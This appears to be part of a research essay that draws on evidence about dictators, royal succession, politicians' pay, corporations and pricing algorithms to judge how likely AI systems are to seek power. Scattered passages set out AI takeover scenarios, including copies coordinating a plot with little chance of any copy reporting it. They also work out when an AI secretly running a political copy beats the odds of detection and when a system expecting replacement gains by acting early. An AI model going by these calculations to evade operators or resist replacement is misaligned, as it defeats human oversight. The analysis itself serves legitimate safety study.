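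Much less of the human evidence applies to a large number of AI copies that can do everything for one another, including the physical work. Hobbes's rough equality would no longer hold between them and people, since killing one copy would do little harm to the rest. The copies also might not need to reward each other for loyalty. If each wants a certain disease cured, none gains by betraying another that is working on the cure. But if each wants a high score for itself, they are rivals, and Svolik's findings about insiders may apply to them. Sharing the same code therefore does not ensure cooperation, and systems from competing companies may not even share code.

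Copies would also make it less likely that someone exposes a plot. Suppose a plot needs 20 people and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%. If the plot instead needs 20 copies of one system that all behave alike, and there is a one-in-ten chance that their training has made them report such plots, the chance of a report is only 10%. For real copies, the chance would fall somewhere in between, because they would receive different instructions and see different evidence. Their similarity also helps developers, who can learn something about all the copies by testing one.

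The established autocrat is the closest human precedent for a group of AI copies that no longer needs people. Svolik finds that once a dictator's allies can no longer threaten him, he is most likely to lose power for reasons unrelated to them. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and an uprising overthrew Muammar Gaddafi. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for half a century before he retired, and Stalin kept power until he had a stroke. Like Hussein and Gaddafi, AI copies could face resistance, in their case from governments or rival AI systems, if any were still strong enough.

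## Leaders' deaths, ages and time horizons

Even a ruler whom nobody can remove will die. People may seek less power than they could use because they will not live long enough to enjoy it. If so, software that does not age might seek much more.

### How the years left change the sums

An agent's time horizon is how far ahead the consequences it cares about extend. Carlsmith's account of incentives requires a horizon long enough for the agent to gain power and use it. Suppose that seizing power takes someone ten years, and that the effort, danger and lost comforts make him worse off by 1 unit in each of them. Power then makes him better off by 1.5 units a year for the rest of his life. If he has 15 years left, he loses 10 units and gains 7.5, a net loss of 2.5. With 20 years left he has a net gain of 5, and with 100 a net gain of 125, even though he values power equally in all three cases.

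These sums count a benefit 90 years away as fully as one next year, which few people would do. The last column below discounts the future by 5% a year:

| Years left | Gain without discounting | Gain with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −2.5 | −3.7 |
| 20 | 5 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 125 | 10.5 |
| No limit | No limit | 10.7 |

For someone who discounts at this rate, living forever is worth only 0.2 more than living another century. A long life greatly increases the value of power only for an agent that also cares about the distant future. The risk of losing power has much the same effect as discounting. A ruler with a one-in-twenty chance of being overthrown each year has little reason to plan for his ninetieth year in office, even if he never ages.

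### Deaths in office

A ruler's death would make little difference to anyone else if every new ruler continued the last one's policies. Economists have tested this by measuring how economies change when leaders die. They study deaths rather than all changes of leader because voters and plotters often remove leaders during a slump, and the economy might have recovered anyway.

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. The most common cause was heart disease, and a heart attack is about as likely in a boom as in a recession. They had enough data to study 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000. For each, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the average in the five years after.

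A new leader may be better or worse than the old one, so Jones and Olken looked for unusually large changes in economic growth in either direction. They found such changes after the deaths of autocrats. Their estimates imply that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. The effect was strongest where the autocrat faced no political parties or legislature. They detected no effect for democratic leaders, but the sample included only 22, so they could have missed a modest one. When they moved the dates of death back by five or six years as a check, the unusual changes disappeared.

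One of their examples is China, where growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death. *Leader Value Added* cautions that such results show that leaders matter in general but reveal little about any particular leader. China might have changed course in the late 1970s even if Mao had lived.

Assassination attempts provide a similar test. Troubled countries probably have more of them, but chance often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the same two economists, compared attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed. Countries whose autocrat was killed were more likely to move towards democracy than those whose autocrat survived. The deaths of democratic leaders made no comparable difference.

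Both comparisons suggest that death interrupts what powerful rulers are doing, at least where institutions do not constrain them, but they do not show whether rulers behave differently because they expect to die.

### Why a secure ruler plunders less

In the 1920s, the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily, yet most people there seem to have preferred him to the roving bandits he fought. Olson (1993) offers an explanation in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry because he will not be back for the next harvest. A "stationary bandit" who holds a territory can tax every harvest, so he leaves people enough to make work worthwhile and protects them from other thieves. Olson compares him to a rancher who makes sure his cattle have water.

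McGuire and Olson (1996) formalized the theory in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. They say such a ruler has an "encompassing" stake in his subjects' productivity. When he collects a third of any increase in national income, he will pay for a million-dollar road if it raises income by more than three million dollars, but not if it raises income by only two million.

This restraint depends on how long the ruler expects to last. Olson argues that a ruler gains by confiscating any asset that is worth more now than the tax it will yield during his remaining time in power. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last five years would collect only 40 in tax, so he gains more by seizing the mill, while one who expects to last 20 years would collect 160 and gains more by leaving it alone. Olson suggests that subjects therefore had good reason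 to be sincere when they said "long live the king."

A longer horizon thus makes power more valuable to a ruler and also gives him a reason to treat his subjects better. He does so out of self-interest, and Olson's ruler still sets taxes at whatever rate brings in the most money. Olson thinks the worst harms of autocracy come from rulers' appetites for military power, prestige and more territory, and a ruler with many years ahead of him has more time to pursue all three.

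Jones and Olken's data allow a rough test of Olson's theory. If rulers plundered more as death approached, growth should tend to improve more after an old autocrat dies than after a younger one does. Jones and Olken found that neither a leader's age nor his time in office predicted the change in growth. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the sample is small and an old ruler may want to leave his son a rich country.

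### Kings and their heirs

A king who expects his son to succeed him may plan beyond his own death. An heir is also a danger, because he gains the throne as soon as the king is gone. But if a king has no heir, his nobles have little reason to stay loyal in his old age, since nobody can promise to reward them after he dies.

Europe's monarchies dealt with this dilemma in different ways. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherited. Under agnatic seniority, common in Slavic countries, the throne passed to the king's next brother before any of his sons. In elective monarchies, the elite chose a king, usually from the royal family. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, collected data on 961 monarchs in 42 states between 1000 and 1800:

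| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed by domestic rivals | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap to successor in years | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

The age gap may explain much of the difference. A son of 20 whose father is 45 can expect to inherit with decades of life ahead of him, so he is better off waiting than risking a coup. A brother of 40 may die before the king does, which gives him a reason to seize power now and makes him more dangerous than the son.

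The table may exaggerate the benefits of primogeniture if only kings who were already secure could introduce it. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore compared periods within the same state, and found that the risk of deposition was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a king could have changed the law just as his dynasty was growing stronger. Kokkonen and Sundell also counted a succession law only if at least one monarch came to the throne under it and survived his first year without being deposed, which leaves out any attempt at primogeniture that failed immediately.

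Kings succeeded by a brother were at least four times as likely to have been deposed as kings succeeded by a son. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a usurper rarely hands the crown to his victim's son. Deposition may therefore determine who succeeds as much as the expected successor determines whether a king is deposed.

In later work quoted in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, Kokkonen and Sundell used monarchs' natural deaths much as Jones and Olken used modern leaders' deaths. Across 28 states and 800 years, these deaths substantially raised the risk of civil war, but primogeniture reduced the danger because a clear heir gave nobles less to fight about.

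Olson's theory implies that longer reigns should also have made monarchs less inclined to plunder. Over an average reign under primogeniture, a king would have collected 173 in tax from the mill, well above its value of 100. Under agnatic seniority he would have collected only 73, so a king who thought only of himself should have seized the mill.

### Longer horizons and war

The same patience can harm a ruler's rivals. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) models two sides that compete for a prize every year and cannot trust each other to disarm. They can divide the prize peacefully while paying for arms, or they can fight, and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on.

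A hypothetical example shows how the time horizon matters. Two equally strong sides contest a prize worth 10 a year, and each spends 2 a year on arms. Under peace they split the prize, so each gets 5 − 2, or 3 a year. War destroys half of the first year's prize and gives each side an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 0.5 × 5 − 2, or 0.5, in that year. In later years the winner takes all 10 and no longer needs arms, so each side can expect 5 a year. Peace is therefore better over two years, by 6 to 5.5, but war is better over three, by 10.5 to 9, and its advantage grows with every further year.

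McBride and Skaperdas also tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants chose between a certain payment from settling and an uncertain one from conflict, and the experimenters varied the chance that the game would continue. The more likely it was to continue, the more often people chose conflict. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* had earlier reported similar results from a game in which the two sides' bargaining strength changed over time.

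Many other experiments have found that people cooperate more when they expect to meet again, because anyone who cheats can be punished later. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, by contrast, a defeated side cannot punish anyone. A long time horizon therefore gives people more reason to cooperate with rivals they expect to face again, but also more reason to eliminate those rivals permanently.

If remaining years of life mattered most, young leaders should start more wars than old ones, since they have longer to enjoy a victory. The evidence is mixed. Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam found in 2005 that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate military disputes, though this varied by regime type. But countries may choose older leaders when they expect conflict. Andrew Bertoli, Allan Dafoe and Robert Trager tried to avoid this confounder by studying close elections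 between candidates of very different ages, and found fewer disputes where the older candidate had narrowly won.

The second result fits the horizon argument better, but younger leaders may also be more aggressive by temperament or have less experience of war. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died in office, but wars are so rare that their sample may have been too small to reveal one.

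### Whether death is what holds people back

Mortality poorly explains why most young adults never seek power. In the example without discounting, the plan's gains make up for its losses in less than 17 years, and a healthy 25-year-old can expect to have about three times that long left to live. If she doesn't seek power, it is more likely because she would probably fail, cares little about the distant future or has something better to do.

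Many dictators lose power to insiders while they are still alive, so death is not the main way their rule ends. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age. The effect may be much larger for the few who, like Stalin, had nobody left to fear. The paper also mentions the economist Bryan Caplan's view that the need to replace dead leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

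People also care about what happens after they die. Olson notes that people in stable democracies set up trusts for their great-grandchildren and foundations they expect to last indefinitely. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that many people in ethnic and religious conflicts value the future highly because they identify with the future of their group or hope for salvation. Someone fighting for a church, for example, may think centuries ahead even if he expects to die soon.

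Royal families are ambiguous evidence that leaders care about what happens after they die. Krishnarajan, Moller and Sundell studied 27 European monarchies and found that children and siblings helped protect monarchs from challengers at home and abroad, so even a king who cared only about himself had a reason to raise an heir. Trusts and foundations are better evidence, because most of their benefits come after the founder's death.

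Mortality makes it harder to pass on power intact, even for people who care about what happens after they die. A founder cannot make sure that his grandson shares his aims, and a church may come to preach something its first members would have hated. An institution that outlives its leaders may still lose power. The Catholic Church has outlived its past popes, but it lost its territory to the new kingdom of Italy in the 19th century.

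### AI systems that need not age

Developers can store copies of an AI system and run them again years later, but how long a system could last does not determine how far ahead it plans. A system with no goals beyond its current task would reject the ten-year plan in the example, even if its files survived for centuries. LeCun made the same point about Russell's coffee-fetching robot.

A system with a short horizon can still be dangerous. Like Olson's roving bandit, it has no reason to preserve what it won't need later, and it may be able to gain power much faster than a person could. If the stage of the plan that brings losses lasted one year instead of ten, an agent with only two years left would gain 0.5 overall.

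Many systems may expect developers to replace them with a newer model. A system that expects its successor to share its goals can leave slow plans for the successor to finish, like a king with a loyal son. If it expects the successor to have different goals, it has a reason to act soon, like the ageing brother who would otherwise lose his chance, but only if it has a reasonable chance of success.

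It is also unclear what counts as the same AI system over time. One model may hold thousands of separate conversations at once, and each may end within minutes. A copy that cares only about how its own conversation goes has a time horizon that ends with the conversation, but a copy that wants a disease cured can have a much longer one, just as a believer may help build a cathedral that others will finish. A system's time horizon therefore depends more on what it wants than on whether it thinks of the other copies as itself.

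### Regimes that outlast their founders

AI could also help human rulers overcome the limits of a lifetime. Finnveden and colleagues consider what would become possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that a regime could use it to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, in three steps:

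- **Preserving the goals.** A written constitution leaves later readers to guess what its authors would have thought about new problems. A regime could instead store whole AI minds that had learned its founders' views in detail, with copies in many places.
- **Carrying them out.** AI systems would replace the officials and soldiers who might otherwise change their minds or rebel. When a hard case came up, the regime could restart an original copy and ask for its judgement.
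- **Preventing disruption.** A regime that already dominated the world could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building a rival power.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares consulting the stored copies to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about the second step. It requires developers to give AI systems exactly the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. If developers fail but keep building more capable systems, AI systems with other goals will probably end up in charge. The systems' goals might also shift as they learn. The regime could reduce random drift by asking several copies and following the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of misjudging a case, the majority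 of three will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But voting would not help if the same new evidence misled all the copies. A cautious regime might therefore forbid any inquiry that could change its systems' values, including some kinds of philosophy.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such a regime is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one. The third step also depends on the regime having no serious rivals, which no ruler in Kokkonen and Sundell's data could count on.

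Such a regime would have a longer horizon than any dynasty, but Olson's reason for treating subjects well might no longer apply. His stationary bandit protects people because they produce the wealth he taxes. If machines produced nearly all of it, the regime could plan centuries ahead and still have little economic reason to treat people well. Their welfare would then depend on whether the founders had made it one of the regime's goals. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the same methods could preserve basic human rights, or could fix only the right to vote on changes and leave everything else open.

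## Economic studies of why able people avoid politics

A young scientist with decades in which to gain and enjoy power may still prefer to run a laboratory. Power would help her with many of her goals, but she would have to give up a career she values more. On this reading, LeCun is right that clever people mostly stay out of politics, but they need not dislike power. They stay out because they are satisfied with their best alternative, one of the terms in Carlsmith's account of incentives. They should then be more willing to enter politics if that alternative gets worse or office becomes more rewarding. Economists have modeled this choice and tested their models with data on politicians' pay.

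### Why the less able may stand for office

Caselli and Morelli (2004), in *Bad politicians*, divide citizens into two types. Outside politics, able citizens earn *k* and less able ones earn 1, where *k* is greater than 1. Anyone who holds office receives π instead, which covers salary, later earnings, status and the pleasure of power. Standing for election costs φ, and a candidate wins with probability *P*. An able citizen stands only if

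*P*(π − *k*) ≥ φ

For a less able citizen, 1 replaces *k*, which makes the left side larger. So whenever an able citizen is willing to stand, a less able one with the same chance of winning is willing too.

Suppose that one lawyer earns 100 a year and a less able one earns 50, that office is worth 105, and that standing costs 8. The abler lawyer stays out even if she is certain to win, because she would spend 8 to gain 5. The other stands even if he has only a one in two chance of winning, because his expected gain is 0.5 × 55 = 27.5, which is more than the 8 he would spend. Even if voters know that she would govern better, they cannot elect her because she is not on the ballot. Caselli and Morelli stress that the argument would hold even if status and power were the only rewards of office.

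Less able incumbents can make this situation last. Suppose the weaker lawyer wins, and campaigns well enough to pass for an able candidate. If he and his colleagues raise the value of office to 140 for the next term, able people will enter and his chance of re-election may fall to one in four. The abler lawyer now stands, because his expected gain of 0.25 × 40, or 10, exceeds the cost of standing. The weaker lawyer's expected gain, after the cost of standing, falls from 19.5 to 14.5 even though the office is worth more. He will vote to keep its value at 105 unless better government is worth more than 5 to him. Incumbents can keep the value of office low by holding down salaries, or by leaving their successors a civil service so bad that the job is miserable.

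Caselli and Morelli apply the same reasoning to honesty. Someone who takes bribes gains more from holding office than someone who does not, so low official rewards deter honest people most. If they are right, politicians may be unusually willing to misuse power, and we should be careful about judging human ambition from them.

In this model no single politician can noticeably improve the government. In *Paying Politicians*, Messner and Polborn (2003) consider a single post, such as a seat on a university committee, where the holder's performance affects every candidate. In one example, the post is unpaid and leaving it empty is worth 0. The least able candidate would provide a service worth 1 to everyone, and the others would provide up to 1.4. Serving usually costs a person between 0.5 and 0.99, with a 2% chance that it costs 2.

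The least able candidate knows that he will have to serve only if nobody better stands, so he stands 98% of the time. A better candidate can therefore expect a payoff of at least 0.98 if she stays out, but at most 0.9 (1.4 − 0.5) if she serves, so none of the better candidates stands, however many there are. A pay rise can make good candidates less willing to stand, because they can rely more on weak ones to come forward, although high enough pay attracts them.

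Whether the better candidate holds back depends on whether someone else tolerable is willing to do the job. If she were the only candidate left, she would stand 98% of the time.

### Mayors' pay in Italy

Comparing well-paid politicians with badly paid ones is a poor test of these models, because towns that attract able mayors may also choose to pay them more. Italian law sets mayors' pay by population, so *Do Better Paid Politicians Perform Better?* (Gagliarducci and Nannicini, 2011) compares towns just above and just below a threshold. It uses the threshold at 5,000 inhabitants because most others also change such things as the size of the council. In 2000, a mayor just below this threshold earned 2,169 euros a month before tax, and one just above it earned 2,789. In the 1990s, mayors just above it earned 33% more than those just below.

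Gagliarducci and Nannicini's sample covers 3,039 mayoral terms that began between 1993 and 2001. At the threshold of 5,000 inhabitants, candidates' schooling rose by 0.9 years from an average of about 14, and elected mayors' schooling rose by almost as much. They also looked for jumps at 500 false thresholds. They found no jump as large at the false thresholds below 5,000, and found one at only about one in twenty of those above it. At 1,000 inhabitants, where pay rose by only 12%, better-educated people were no more likely to stand.

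This is good evidence that some educated people had stayed out of politics because office paid too little. But schooling is only a rough measure of ability. Among Swedish men, it correlates at 0.51 with scores on the army's cognitive test.

A law of December 2021, which raised mayors' pay by 33 to 59% in towns of up to 30,000 people, had less effect. *Pay Incentives to Run for Local Governments* (Cerqua, Nocito and Pinto, 2026) compared towns that voted in 2022 or 2023 with similar towns that had voted just before the law. More newcomers stood for mayor, but only in 2023, and the education and professional background of those elected did not improve overall. In poorer towns, the average education of councillors fell.

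The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Pay had depended on population since 1963, so people near the old threshold had much longer to respond than those affected by the new pay rise, which took full effect only in 2024. Messner and Polborn's model also allows for both results, since a pay rise makes weak candidates keener to run too.

### Test scores of Swedish politicians

Sweden provides a harder test, because most of its municipal councillors keep their ordinary jobs and receive only a fee for attending meetings. If low rewards keep able people out, these councils should be full of the less able. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, collected records of more than 200,000 people who stood for parliament or a municipal council between 1982 and 2010. They linked these to tax data and, for men born between 1951 and 1980, to the army scores that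 Barak and Edelman cite. The tests of cognitive ability and leadership each run from 1 to 9, with population averages of 5.1 and 5.3. The figures below are for 2011:

| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stood for a council but lost | 5.5 | 5.5 | 286 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
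| Chief executives (250 or more employees) | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |

Contrary to that prediction, even the councillors scored above average. Over six elections, mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the population in cognitive ability, and members of parliament 0.84. Elected politicians' lead over their own brothers was about 70% as large as their lead over the population, so family connections cannot explain most of the difference. The politicians had also earned more than average before taking office, so they had more to lose by entering politics.

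Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that models based on opportunity costs and material rewards cannot explain such results. Caselli and Morelli could answer that π includes psychological rewards, and that able people will stand for office if these are large enough. But nobody has a good measure of psychological rewards, so this would let the model fit almost any result. They could better defend the model by pointing out that councillors who keep their jobs give up their evenings but not their careers.

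That defence does not apply to mayors and members of parliament, who work full-time and scored higher still. But full-time office is well paid in Sweden, and pay seems to matter there, though the evidence is only correlational. Leading local politicians were abler where mayors earned more relative to their neighbours. Politicians from occupations in which earnings rise steeply with age had a smaller advantage in ability over others in those occupations, perhaps because the ablest people there have most to lose by leaving. Even in parties with almost no chance of winning a paid post, politicians scored above average, which Dal Bó and colleagues take as a sign that many want to serve for its own sake.

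Parties also select for ability, so the scores do not show that able people want office more than others do. Candidates near the top of a party's list had higher scores than those further down. Losing candidates are the closest available evidence of who is willing to stand, because voters had not chosen them. They scored only about 0.2 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, and even this gap may overstate the link between ability and willingness because parties had chosen them.

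Doctors had the highest cognitive scores but earned less than mayors and members of parliament. Some of this pay gap may reflect age, as the doctors include people at the start of their careers. Doctors also cannot easily move into parliament, because most members first spend years in municipal politics. Still, loss of income does not seem to be the main reason doctors stay out of politics, and many may just prefer medicine.

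### High cost or lack of interest

One doctor may stay out of politics because she finds it dull, while another would love to be a minister but cannot afford to leave her practice. Their political records are the same, so to tell them apart we need to see what they do when the cost of entering politics changes.

Higher pay should attract the first doctor but not the second. Politicians do respond to money. Caselli and Morelli describe a 35% pay rise that the US Congress approved for its members, which also greatly increased pensions for those still in office at the end of 1992. A significant number of members postponed retirement to qualify. But someone who stands because the job pays 600 euros a month more may want the money more than the power. The response also varies by office. Caria, Cerina and Nieddu (2023), in *Choosing not to lead*, note that studies of national and European legislators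 have found that higher pay has no clear effect on their quality, or even lowers it.

Part-time office is a better test, because it lets people keep their careers. Caria and colleagues studied Italian towns between 1985 and 1990, when councillors chose the mayor and a small executive from among themselves. Above 5,000 inhabitants, mayors' pay rose by almost 30% and members of the executive, previously unpaid, received 45% of a mayor's salary. The voting system changed at the same threshold, so Caria and colleagues used only towns where one party was likely to win a majority under either system. Above the threshold, councillors had about 0.8 more years of schooling and executives 0.6 more, but mayors were no better educated. This is probably because a lawyer, for example, could keep her clients while sitting on the executive but would have little time for them as mayor. If this explanation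 is right, these educated councillors were interested in office but unwilling to give up their work to become mayor.

Retired people give up even less by entering politics, since they have no career to interrupt. Caria and colleagues found that mayors were more often retired than other officeholders, as we would expect if work had been keeping people from the post. But retired people may also run because they want company or something to do. Researchers could use registers like Sweden's to follow the same people before and after they stop work. If careers had held them back, candidacies should rise most at retirement among those who had earned the most, whereas retirement should make little difference if able people are simply uninterested.

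Many people probably stay out of politics because it doesn't interest them. Swedish candidates pay almost nothing to stand, and most seats take up only spare time, yet only 200,000 of the roughly 14 million people in the registers stood, or about one in 70. The share is also low because parties have a limited number of places on their lists and some of the 14 million were too young to stand for most of the period. A council seat brings little power, so someone who would turn one down might still accept a great deal of power if offered it.

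### When a second copy is cheap

Suppose a scientist can achieve 100 units of what she cares about in a laboratory or 80 in politics. She has only one working life, so she chooses the laboratory. An AI system with the same goals and abilities that can run a second copy of itself by giving up 1 unit can do both, and achieves 100 + 80 − 1 = 179. Politics would be worthwhile for the system even if it yielded only 2 units, because the system gives up only 1 unit to enter it, while the scientist would give up 100.

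Messner and Polborn's example would also change if candidates could easily copy themselves. A candidate worth 1.4 who could serve at a cost of 0.01 would get 1.39 by standing and 0.98 by leaving the post to the weakest candidate, so she would no longer have a reason to leave it to him.

The price of 1 assumes that computing power is plentiful. If the only free processor could run another laboratory copy worth 90, using it for politics would mean giving up the 90, and the system should stick to science. But each extra copy in the same laboratory will probably add less than the one before. If the first four would add 100, 90, 81 and 73, a system with room for four copies does best to put three in the laboratory and one in politics. Scarcity therefore limits how many copies go into politics, but it may not keep them all out, as it keeps out the scientist.

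The system may also have no say, because operators decide what copies do. A company that runs a model for drug research has no reason to pay for a political copy. If the system started one in secret, it might lose its laboratory work as well. If discovery would leave it with nothing, the secret copy is worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is below about 44%. At that point, the expected payoff is 0.56 × 180 − 1, roughly the 100 it could have had safely. Operators who monitor their computers closely could make the risk much higher than that. They could also put a copy into politics themselves, to lobby for the company.

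All these calculations assume that the system values what politics would bring. The 80 units measure progress towards its goals, and a system that wants only to finish one experiment might gain nothing from political influence, in which case it would lose 1 unit by making the copy. Easy copying removes the conflict between politics and a career, but it doesn't make anyone interested in politics, so a doctor who finds politics dull would still not send a copy of herself.

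## Firms and states as evidence about non-human agents

Organisations resemble future AI systems more than individual people do in several ways. They can do many things at once, so a drug company can run a laboratory while lobbying parliament, but a scientist can't copy herself to do both. They can outlive their members, as the Bank of England, founded in 1694, has done. They pool abilities, so an aircraft maker can build a jet that no single engineer could design. They can also pursue goals that no member shares. A tobacco company may try to sell more cigarettes even if all its employees wish people would stop smoking and only want to keep their jobs.

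If capable agents tend to seek power whatever their goals, large firms and states should do so too. Their record should then give some idea of how dangerous such power-seeking is.

### The case against AI, applied to corporations

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses corporations to question the usual argument for AI catastrophe. As she summarises it, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, and those goals will probably be disastrous for people, because nobody knows how to specify good goals reliably and most goals give a system a reason to control everything. They would then take control of the future, either suddenly or by accumulating resources.

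Grace repeats the argument with "corporations" in place of "AI systems". Corporations pursue goals, nobody can give them exactly the goals society would want, and they can do far more than any individual, so the argument seems to show that they will ruin the future too. It identifies real problems with corporations, but few people think these threaten human survival. Someone might reply that corporations are safer because they consist of people, or because they are not clever or consistent enough to take over. Grace answers that the argument about AI should then include these conditions and explain why AI systems would not meet them. She still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

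She also doubts that being smarter than one person would bring much power. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans, thanks to knowledge and cooperation built up over many lifetimes. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann was one of them. On this view, a system somewhat smarter than a person is like one more gifted employee whose wages go to its owner.

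But Grace guesses that AI systems would absorb recorded knowledge and coordinate with one another better than people do. Thousands of them working together would resemble an organisation more than an employee, so the record of organisations becomes more relevant.

### Whether people can form a superintelligence

In a Twitter reply to the essay, Nate Soares said that people cannot combine to form a superintelligent corporation. He added that if they could, he would want somebody to give the corporation human values too.

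One of Grace's own examples supports him. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, then society as a whole can't either, and the first AI system that can will have overtaken everyone at once. Adding people helps most with work they can divide, such as building ten thousand houses, so a corporation can do far more than a person without being much better at the hardest single steps. Its failure to take over the world is therefore weak evidence about a system that would be superhuman in both the amount of work it can do and the difficulty of the steps it can manage, and by the same reasoning so are its successes.

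States are more powerful than firms, and their record is worse. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that governments have built large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them many times. Some governments have also seized great power and brought disaster on many people. No government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever, but the reply's author thinks it plausible, though not probable, that technology will change this. The author is unsure whether this record supports or undermines the case for AI risk.

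Governments also limit what firms can do. None would let a company keep nuclear weapons, for example. But the English East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India until the British government took over in 1858. The peaceful record of most modern corporations may therefore reflect their lack of opportunity more than their goals.

### What the staff bring

The East India Company also shows why organisations are hard to use as evidence about non-human agents. Robert Clive, who won Bengal for the company, made an enormous private fortune there, while the directors in London often complained about the cost of their officers' wars. The company's conquests may therefore reflect the ambitions of individual men with an army rather than an organisation's pursuit of profit.

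Human motives are a confounder in any study of organisations as evidence about non-human agents. Staff bring their own greed, rivalry and loyalty, so a firm's expansion may just be evolved human ambition on a larger scale. For example, a manager may want a bigger department because it raises her rank, even if it lowers profits.

An organisation's restraint may also come from its staff, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. If we knew only that Google had dropped the contract, we might attribute the decision to the company's goals rather than to pressure from its employees.

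Competition can also make organisations more expansionist without changing anyone's motives. Suppose one of ten equal-sized firms reinvests its profits and grows by 10% a year, while the other nine stay the same size. After 30 years it is 17 times as large as each of the others and has about two-thirds of the business. Similarly, if companies keep copying whichever AI systems bring in the most money, systems that acquire resources may become common even if none of them worked out that resources are useful.

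To separate the effect of an organisation's goal from that of its staff, we could compare organisations that have different formal goals but employ similar people. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, for example, both hire doctors and nurses with the same training. In a 2000 paper, the economist Mark Duggan studied a Californian programme that made it more profitable to treat poor patients. Private nonprofit hospitals responded to the money as strongly as for-profit ones did. Hospitals owned by local governments did not, apparently because those governments took the extra revenue.

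Instrumental convergence would predict that the private hospitals would behave alike, since money helps both to pay shareholders and to treat patients. But they may also have behaved alike because similar managers ran them. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to observe agents that pursue a goal without human staff.

### Software that learned to keep prices high

Pricing software is the closest thing to such an agent that economists have studied in detail. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs act as rival firms in a simulated market. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes how the programs repeatedly set their prices at the same time, each learning independently from a short memory of past prices.

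The programs used Q-learning. Each kept a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each possible price in each situation. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another, and updated the table based on the result. Nobody programmed them to cooperate, but on average their profits ended up above the competitive level.

The usual explanation was that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, as members of a cartel do. For example, two petrol stations might each earn 10 a day at a high price and 6 a day at a competitive one, while a station that undercuts the other earns 15 for one day. If the rival responds with a three-day price war, the station that undercut earns 15 + (3 × 6) = 33 over the four days, less than the 40 it would have earned by keeping its price high. Undercutting is more profitable if the rival does nothing, because the station then earns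 15 + (3 × 10) = 45.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the simulation and found the same high prices. Programs that had trained together also reacted to price cuts as Calvano and colleagues had reported. But when they switched off the learning and tested the finished strategies, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that this reaction deterred only price cuts that no profit-maximiser would choose. Better-chosen cuts would have raised profits, and prices stayed high because the programs never tried them.

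This makes the experiment weaker evidence for instrumental convergence. The programs seem to have settled into a profitable habit. If they had discovered the same threats as a human cartel, despite having no greed or rivalry, they would have been a striking example of different agents finding the same means. Such programs can still harm customers without anyone intending it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can lock in high prices forever without communicating, sharing data or being told to collude.

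The result is also fragile. According to the 2025 review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, it depends on details of the algorithm and disappears if the programs experiment with random prices often enough. In one study, it broke down when strategies learned in a training environment were used in a different market. There is also little evidence that real firms use Q-learning much.

Prices in real markets have nevertheless risen where firms adopted pricing software. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cites a study in which margins at German petrol stations rose by 9 to 28%. *Learning to Charge More* cites other research that found increases only at stations with local competitors, as we would expect if the software weakened competition. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), the effect took a couple of years to appear, about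 as long as collusion between people takes.

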